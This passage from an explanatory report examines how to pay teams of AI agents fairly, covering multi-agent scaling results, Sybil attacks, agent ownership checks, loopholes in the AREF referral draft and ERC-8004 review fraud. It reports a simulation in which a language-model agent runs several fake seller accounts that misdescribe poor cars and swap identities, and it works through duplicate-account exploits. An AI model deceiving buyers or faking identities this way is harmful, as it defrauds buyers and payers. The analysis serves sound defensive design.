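An idle subagent leaves the developers' measure of running time unchanged, so Zhang is slightly too generous in describing the measure as penalizing padded parallelism. Zhang also notes that the public material isn't detailed enough to reproduce the training.

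The trained team outscored a single agent running the same model on three tests. On BrowseComp, a test of difficult web research, the team scored 78.4 percent and the single agent 60.6 percent. On WideSearch, which involves collecting information from many sources, the scores were 79.0 and 72.7 percent. On the developers' own test, which they designed to suit parallel work, the scores were 58.3 and 41.6 percent. The team also reached a given score on WideSearch 3 to 4.5 times faster than the single agent.

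These figures don't measure the subagents' value per dollar. According to Moonshot's announcement of *Kimi K2.5*, the lead agent could take up to 15 steps on BrowseComp and each subagent up to 100, so the team may have used far more compute than the single agent.

### When extra agents help

*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with teams given the same amount of compute. Across 260 combinations of models, tasks and team structures, the effect of using a team ranged from very good to very bad.

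| Task | Team | Change from a single agent |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Financial analysis | Lead directs the others | +80.8% |
| Web browsing | Agents talk to each other directly | +9.2% |
| Planning in a game | All types tested | −39% to −70% |

Financial analysis divides easily into separate parts. In the planning task, each step depends on the ones before it, and the agents had to use part of a fixed budget to share what they knew. Extra agents also tended to worsen results once a single agent could solve more than about 45 percent of the tasks.

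By Kim and colleagues' measure, teams whose members worked independently amplified errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for teams with a lead who checked the work. Their statistical model explains only 37 percent of the variation in performance, though it correctly predicted the best team structure for 87 percent of held-out cases.

An operator who adds copies normally buys more compute for them, so these results may understate what the copies would add in practice. The results also come from 2025 models, and much larger teams have since done useful work, such as the thousand agents that wrote a proof of Fermat's Last Theorem. But the planning results still matter to any payer who rewards activity, because agents can complete their subtasks and still produce a worse result than one agent would have.

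Coding teams have a similar difficulty. *Multi-agent Collaboration with State Management* (2026) explains that when more agents divide a job of fixed size, more of them have to edit the same files and make consistent choices. Agents working on separate copies of the code discover conflicts only when they combine the copies. The paper's system, STORM, detects a conflict as soon as an agent tries to save a change. With STORM, raising the maximum team size from two to eight improved results, while the cost rose in proportion to the number of agents. *When the Mythical Man-Month Meets Agentic Web Systems* (2026) cites four other studies in which the gains from adding agents levelled off or turned into losses.

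The same copy can be valuable in one team and harmful in another, depending on the task and how the operator organizes the work. A payer who buys only the finished result can leave the operator to work out which copies help, because the operator loses money on every copy that doesn't.

### Paying once for each new result

Some work can be measured by counting separate items. If the payer wants a list of bugs, or the locations of ten balloons, it can pay a fixed price for each correct new item and nothing for repeats. An operator that has found ten bugs then earns the same whether it reports them from one account or ten, and two operators gain nothing by reporting theirs together. The payer must decide what counts as one item, or operators will report one bug as two.

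Paying only for the first report, however, starts a race. Suppose two operators are looking for an answer worth 10 dollars and each working copy is equally likely to find it first. An operator with k copies against a rival's one wins with probability k/(k+1), the same fraction as under the Shapley value, but here extra accounts are useless without extra working copies. If each copy costs 1.20 dollars to run, a second copy is worth running because it raises the operator's expected earnings by 1.67 dollars. A third is not, because it would add only 0.83 dollars.

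This calculation assumes that the copies search independently. If they look in the same places in the same order, a second copy will rarely find anything before the first, so the operator has little reason to pay for the second copy.

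## Verifying who runs which agents

A flat rate for measured work removes the gain from duplicates, but it pays nothing for recruiting, and some work is hard to measure. A payer who wants to reward recruiters can instead find out which identities belong to the same operator and count each operator once, which removes the conflict in the theorem. Identifying shared operators is hard because those who gain from duplicates have an incentive to hide them.

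### Why false identities are hard to exclude

In *The Sybil Attack* (2002), Douceur considered a network of computers whose only information about one another comes from messages. Each honest computer presents one identity, while a dishonest one may present many. To check whether identities belong to different computers, a computer can rely on a trusted authority, test the identities itself, or accept those that other identities vouch for. Douceur proved that testing and vouching both have serious limits.

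Two strangers can directly show that they are separate participants only by doing something that one could not do alone, such as solving two hard puzzles in the time it takes to solve one. But the test has to be easy enough for the weakest honest participant to pass. If that participant has a laptop, an operator with the computing power of a thousand laptops can pass as a thousand participants. The tests also have to happen at the same time, because otherwise an operator with a single laptop can take them one after another under any number of names.

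Vouching can make things worse. If three accepted identities can admit a newcomer, an operator that already holds three can admit any number of its own. Even an operator with one laptop can exploit 300 honest participants who run their tests at different times. It passes three participants' tests under one name, another three's under a second name, and so on, until it has 100 identities with three vouchers each.

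Douceur concluded that a large network without an authority could exclude false identities only under unrealistic conditions. Everyone would need nearly equal resources, which is not the case if one operator can rent a thousand machines for an hour. All identity tests would also have to happen at the same time across the network, and more participants would have to vouch for each newcomer than there are dishonest participants.

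An authority does not fully solve the problem either. In *A Survey of Solutions to the Sybil Attack*, Levine, Shields and Margolin reviewed 90 papers and found that trusted certification was the most common proposal. They point out that Douceur does not explain how an authority could ensure that nobody gets two certificates. In practice, somebody has to check applicants by hand or in person, and the authority also has to find and revoke stolen certificates.

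### What the payer needs to know

Douceur wanted each participant to have exactly one identity. A payer can let an operator hold a thousand, provided the payer can tell whether money paid to any two identities on a chain ends up with the same owner.

The payer can tell which agents share an owner without knowing the owner's name. A certifying company could keep the name private and give the payer a code for each owner, shared by all of that owner's agents. *Infrastructure for AI Agents* (2025), which discusses ways to link agents to people and companies, mentions an even more private option, in which the payer learns only that a real person is responsible for an agent. That isn't enough information for dividing rewards, because a thousand agents with one owner could all truthfully carry the same statement.

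The payer also has to check who owns an agent and who receives its earnings when it pays, not just when the agent registers. An agent's name may reveal only who made its model. Arbel and colleagues give the example of a network log in which an agent calls itself a version of Claude, which doesn't show who sent it. Registration records can mislead too. Xiong and colleagues found that an account associated with a platform called Nookplot had received 6,975 agent registrations on the Base blockchain and passed 6,909 of them on to different addresses. Under ERC-8004, the registration standard they studied, an owner can transfer an agent's identity to somebody else or direct its earnings to another wallet.

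### What each kind of check proves

No common check answers the payer's question completely:

| Check | What it shows | How one operator can still pass as two |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Agent identifier tied to a legal owner | Which person or company answers for the agent | Register a second company |
| Payment account with customer checks | Who opened the account that receives the money | Use another company's or a friend's account |
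| Deposit | Somebody has put up money | Put up a second deposit |
| Proof of personhood | A distinct human is behind the account | Use another person's proof |

Tomašev and colleagues propose a demanding version of the first check. To enter a market, every agent would need a cryptographic identifier in a central directory, tied to its owner's verified legal identity. This would include agents created by other agents, so a lead agent couldn't bring in anonymous subagents. The proposal comes closest to what the payer needs, but it depends on everyone using one directory. Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Blockchain Empowered Trustworthy Agent Networks*, point out that participants in an open network may have no identity provider in common. Two providers could correctly certify the same operator but give the payer different codes.

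*Who Owns This Agent?* (2026) relies on logs that agent providers already keep, which connect each session to a customer account. Someone harmed by an agent could describe the interaction to the provider, which would then find the session and the account. Agents wouldn't have to reveal their operators in normal use. A payer might use such a system to investigate a suspicious chain, but an operator with accounts at two providers would appear in two sets of logs, and one that runs an open-weight model on its own machines might not appear in any.

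Payment accounts are a natural place to check who runs an agent, because rewards must be paid into them. Banks and many payment companies must verify who their customers are. But they may not be willing or allowed to tell a payer which accounts have the same owner, and anyone can create a cryptocurrency wallet without giving a name.

A deposit can make it expensive to lie about who owns an agent, though it isn't evidence of ownership. Tomašev and colleagues suggest that agents put up money before they take on high-stakes tasks, and lose it if an independent AI overseer finds that they acted maliciously or negligently. Suppose a payer required deposits in the balloon contest, where Carol's second account earned her an extra $1,000. If the payer catches one duplicate in ten and takes back the extra reward, it also has to confiscate at least $9,000 to make the attempt unprofitable on average.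 Honest newcomers would have to put up the same amount, which is more than twice what the team set aside for each balloon. And if the payer returns one deposit before it asks for the next, an owner can reuse the same money for many identities, just as one laptop can take Douceur's tests one after another.

Proof of personhood shows that each account belongs to a different human. It can't distinguish between copies of an agent, as *Toward Web 4.0* explains, but a payer could ask for a proof from the human behind each agent. That would work reasonably well for people who run their own agents but not for companies, because a firm with 50 employees could submit a proof from each of them and collect all the money itself.

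ERC-8004 illustrates how little a check that compares only accounts can achieve. The standard bars an agent's registered owner from rating it, to stop operators from praising their own agents. Xiong and colleagues note that an operator can evade this rule by funding a new wallet and reviewing from it. They traced reviewers' wallets to their first funders and used shared funders to identify groups that were probably coordinated. These groups included 73.5 percent of reviewers on Ethereum, 59.2 percent on BNB Smart Chain and 90.6 percent on Base. After the groups' ratings were removed, 86.8 percent of the rated agents on Base had no ratings left.

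Xiong and colleagues recommend limiting each operator's influence, however many addresses it has, and extending the ban on self-review to all wallets funded from the same source. This would make the fraud harder, but shared funding doesn't prove shared ownership, because two strangers may have received their first money from the same exchange.

### A referral scheme for agents

*Agent Referral and Escrow Framework (AREF)* (Stone, 2026), a proposal for paying agents to recruit other agents, has a similar weakness. It describes how a marketplace could record referrals and pay commissions on them. Stone, who works for SwarmSync.AI, submitted it in September 2026 as an individual draft to the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which develops internet standards. The IETF has not endorsed the draft, which expires in March 2027.

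Under the draft, each referral produces a signed record, and these records can form chains of up to eight referrals. When a recruited agent (the worker) takes a job, the buyer's money stays in escrow until the job is finished or cancelled. The platform charges a fee, half to the buyer and half to the worker, and the recruiter earns a share of it once the worker is paid. Recruiters therefore earn nothing from accounts that never complete a job, which prevents the simplest kind of fraud.

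The recruiter's share depends on how many active recruits it has and how much they generated in platform fees over the last 90 days:

| Tier | Active recruits | Platform fees | Share of the fee |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Scout | 1–2 | Under $2,500 | 20% |
| Builder | 3–7 | $2,500–9,999 | 25% |
| Captain | 8–20 | $10,000–49,999 | 30% |
| Architect | 21 or more | $50,000 or more | 35% |

Only the direct recruiter is guaranteed a commission, even in long chains. A platform may also pay recruiters further up the chain, at rates it chooses, if the records permit.

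Before it accepts a referral, the platform must check that the referrer is not "the same party as the Worker". Stone doesn't define "same party". If the platform compares account identifiers, an operator can pass the check by registering separate accounts as the referrer and the worker.

Suppose an operator's agents generate $12,000 in platform fees over 90 days. With no referrer, the operator gets no commission. The next table shows what the operator would earn by registering its own referrer and dividing the same work among several workers, assuming that one tier applies to the whole period. The table has two columns because Stone doesn't explain which tier applies when the number of recruits and the fees correspond to different tiers.

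| Accounts | If the lower tier applies | If the higher tier applies |
| --- | --- | --- |
| One worker, no referrer | $0 | $0 |
| Referrer and 1 worker | $2,400 | $3,600 |
| Referrer and 8 workers | $3,600 | $3,600 |
| Referrer and 21 workers | $3,600 | $4,200 |

The commission effectively discounts the operator's own fees. A $3,600 commission returns 60 percent of the workers' half of the fees, which is $6,000. Duplicating workers raises the commission under either reading, by up to $1,200 if the lower tier applies and up to $600 if the higher one does. The extra workers only need to do enough to count as "active", another term Stone leaves undefined.

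The self-referral check also leaves out the buyer. An operator that hires its own worker pays the whole fee and gets back at most 35 percent of it, so fake jobs normally lose money. They can be profitable, though, when a referrer is just below a threshold. Suppose a referrer has 21 genuine recruits who generate $49,000 in fees. If the lower tier applies, it earns 30 percent, or $14,700. By adding $1,000 in fees from jobs between its own agents, it reaches the 35 percent tier and earns $17,500, a net gain of $1,800 after subtracting the added fees.

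Platforms may add a share of each job's full price, at a rate the draft doesn't specify. If that rate is high enough compared with the fee, fake jobs become profitable everywhere. Stone caps this extra payment at $10 per job, $50 a month for each recruited agent and $2,000 a month for each referrer. But an operator can reach the referrer's cap with 40 workers and then register a second referrer with its own workers.

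The rising rates also reward collusion. Two independent referrers who each have four recruits and $5,000 in fees earn 25 percent, or $2,500 between them. If they registered all eight recruits under one account, they would earn 30 percent, or $3,000.

Two other checks are weaker than they look. Platforms must reject a chain that contains the same referral record twice, but every new referral has a new record, so one owner can still appear twice. Whoever opens the escrow names the referrer but doesn't have to include the signed record. The listed checks cover whether the referrer exists and whether its code is correct, but not whether it recruited this worker. A buyer might therefore name its own second account and collect part of the fee. Stone may not have intended this, since a later step requires the platform to confirm that the record hasn't expired.

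The W3C AI Knowledge Representation Community Group found a related problem in four earlier drafts by Stone. One draft raises an agent's trust tier after 10, 50 and 200 sessions. An operator that runs both buying and selling agents could get them to the top tier by having them work for each other, and top-tier agents can be paid with only optional verification of their work. The group's informal note also objects that the marketplace and the verifier are in effect the same company in the only known deployment.

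A platform that used AREF could close most of these gaps by comparing the verified owners of the accounts, including the buyer's, and counting recruited owners instead of accounts.

### One agent behind several sellers

Karten and colleagues tested how well buyers protect themselves when they have no records of who owns which seller accounts. Besides the price competition described earlier, *Agent Bazaar* simulates a market in which twelve sellers offer used cars to twelve buyers over 50 rounds. In different versions, a single language model agent controlled none, three, six or nine of the sellers. It sold only cars in poor condition, advertised them as being in better condition, and wrote each account's listings in a different style. New accounts started with a reputation of 80 percent. When an account's share of positive reviews fell below 30 percent, the agent replaced it with a new one.

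With three false sellers, fraud accounted for less than 5 percent of the market's revenue. With nine, it accounted for 10 to 17 percent, depending on which model the buyers used. So the buyers avoided most of the bad cars even when three quarters of the sellers were fraudulent. But they also became more cautious, and bids fell from about ten per round to six. Each result comes from only three runs.

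Honest sellers kept near-perfect reputations in the reviews, while those of the false sellers dropped to between 40 and 50 percent. Buyers didn't use this difference consistently, so Karten and colleagues told them to compare each car's price, description and seller reputation, and to learn from their own past purchases. When there were six false sellers and the buyers ran on Gemini, these instructions reduced the fraudulent share of revenue by about 30 percent, and the amount of trade stayed about the same.

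They also trained a small model, Qwen 3.5 9B, to play the buyer. Its detection rate rose from 88 to 92 percent, even though the average number of false sellers increased from three to about seven during training. It still bought 11 percent of fraudulent listings. During training, it bought only 17 to 33 percent of honest ones, so honest sellers lost some sales because of its caution.

These defences detect bad offers but don't reveal which accounts have the same owner. An operator that inserts a duplicate into a referral chain can still deliver good work, as Carol did when she reported a real balloon through her second account, so a sceptical buyer would have no reason to reject it.

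### The costs of checking owners

If every payer saw the same code for an owner, payers could combine their records and follow that owner from market to market. Stone warns of the same problem with referral codes and recommends using each one as narrowly as possible. A certifying company could reduce the risk by giving each payer a different code for the same owner, since a payer only has to compare identities on its own chains. The certifying company would still know which codes belong to which owner, and *Infrastructure for AI Agents* suggests restricting access to such information to authorized parties, for example during legal action.

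Checks also keep people out. Someone without official documents or a bank account may be unable to pass them, and others will give up because of the effort. The balloon team could hardly have recruited so many people so quickly if each had needed to show a passport. Using reputation instead of documents still leaves a barrier, since according to Levine and colleagues, systems in which trust spreads outwards from trusted members inevitably penalize newcomers, who have to help others before they get anything back.

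An operator can get around even strict checks by setting up two shell companies, which do no real business, and giving each its own agents and bank account. Every record is then accurate, but the payer still sees two owners. The payer could ask who ultimately owns each company, but the operator could register one in a friend's name.

A company costs more to set up than an account, but an operator can reuse the same company for many tasks. Levine and colleagues report that recurring fees deter false identities better than one-time fees, so the yearly cost of keeping a company may matter more than the cost of founding it. A payer can also use the fixed-total geometric mechanism with a small r to limit the damage from shell companies it fails to notice.

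### Leaving identities open

Many payments between agents are too small to justify any of these checks. In *Anduin*, Ramji, Zeng and colleagues (2026) analyzed 66 million agent transactions worth $6.1 million in total, or about nine cents each. They propose rating sellers by their payment histories, without verifying anyone's identity. A seller's rating depends on chains of past payments that connect the seller to the buyer's trusted network, so an operator gains little by having its accounts pay one another. In simulated attacks on 813 buyers, manipulating the ratings cost the equivalent of 20 percent of those buyers' total spending and was about 23 times harder than under a standard method that relies on similarities between buyers.

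AgentValve, the payment system by Zhang and colleagues, also leaves identities open and relies on capping what suspect accounts can draw. For example, if honest agents have two links to a dishonest operator and each carries 10 units of trust, they can lose at most 20 units to that operator. Each payment ties up some of this trust until the buyer reports on the result. A good report frees the trust for later payments, and a bad one uses it up permanently. In tests with up to 10,000 false identities, the buyers' exposure stayed within the limit.

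This doesn't contradict Douceur, because AgentValve starts from a set of accounts that everyone trusts. A new seller pays a fee for its first link, which connects it to one of these accounts. Dishonest buyers can use up other people's trust by leaving false bad reports, but they first have to pay honest sellers, and the damage can't exceed a fixed multiple of those payments.

Both systems protect buyers from sellers who take the money and do bad work. They don't show whether Alice and Carol are the same operator, so a payer can't use them to divide a reward correctly along a chain.

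A payer who wants to reward recruiters can still keep most of the task open to anonymous participants. In the balloon contest, the payer could offer the finder's $2,000 to anyone but pay a recruiter only if everyone from that recruiter down to the finder had a verified owner, counting each owner once. Carol would gain nothing from a second account unless she could register it under a different owner. Nobody would earn anything for recruiting an anonymous participant.
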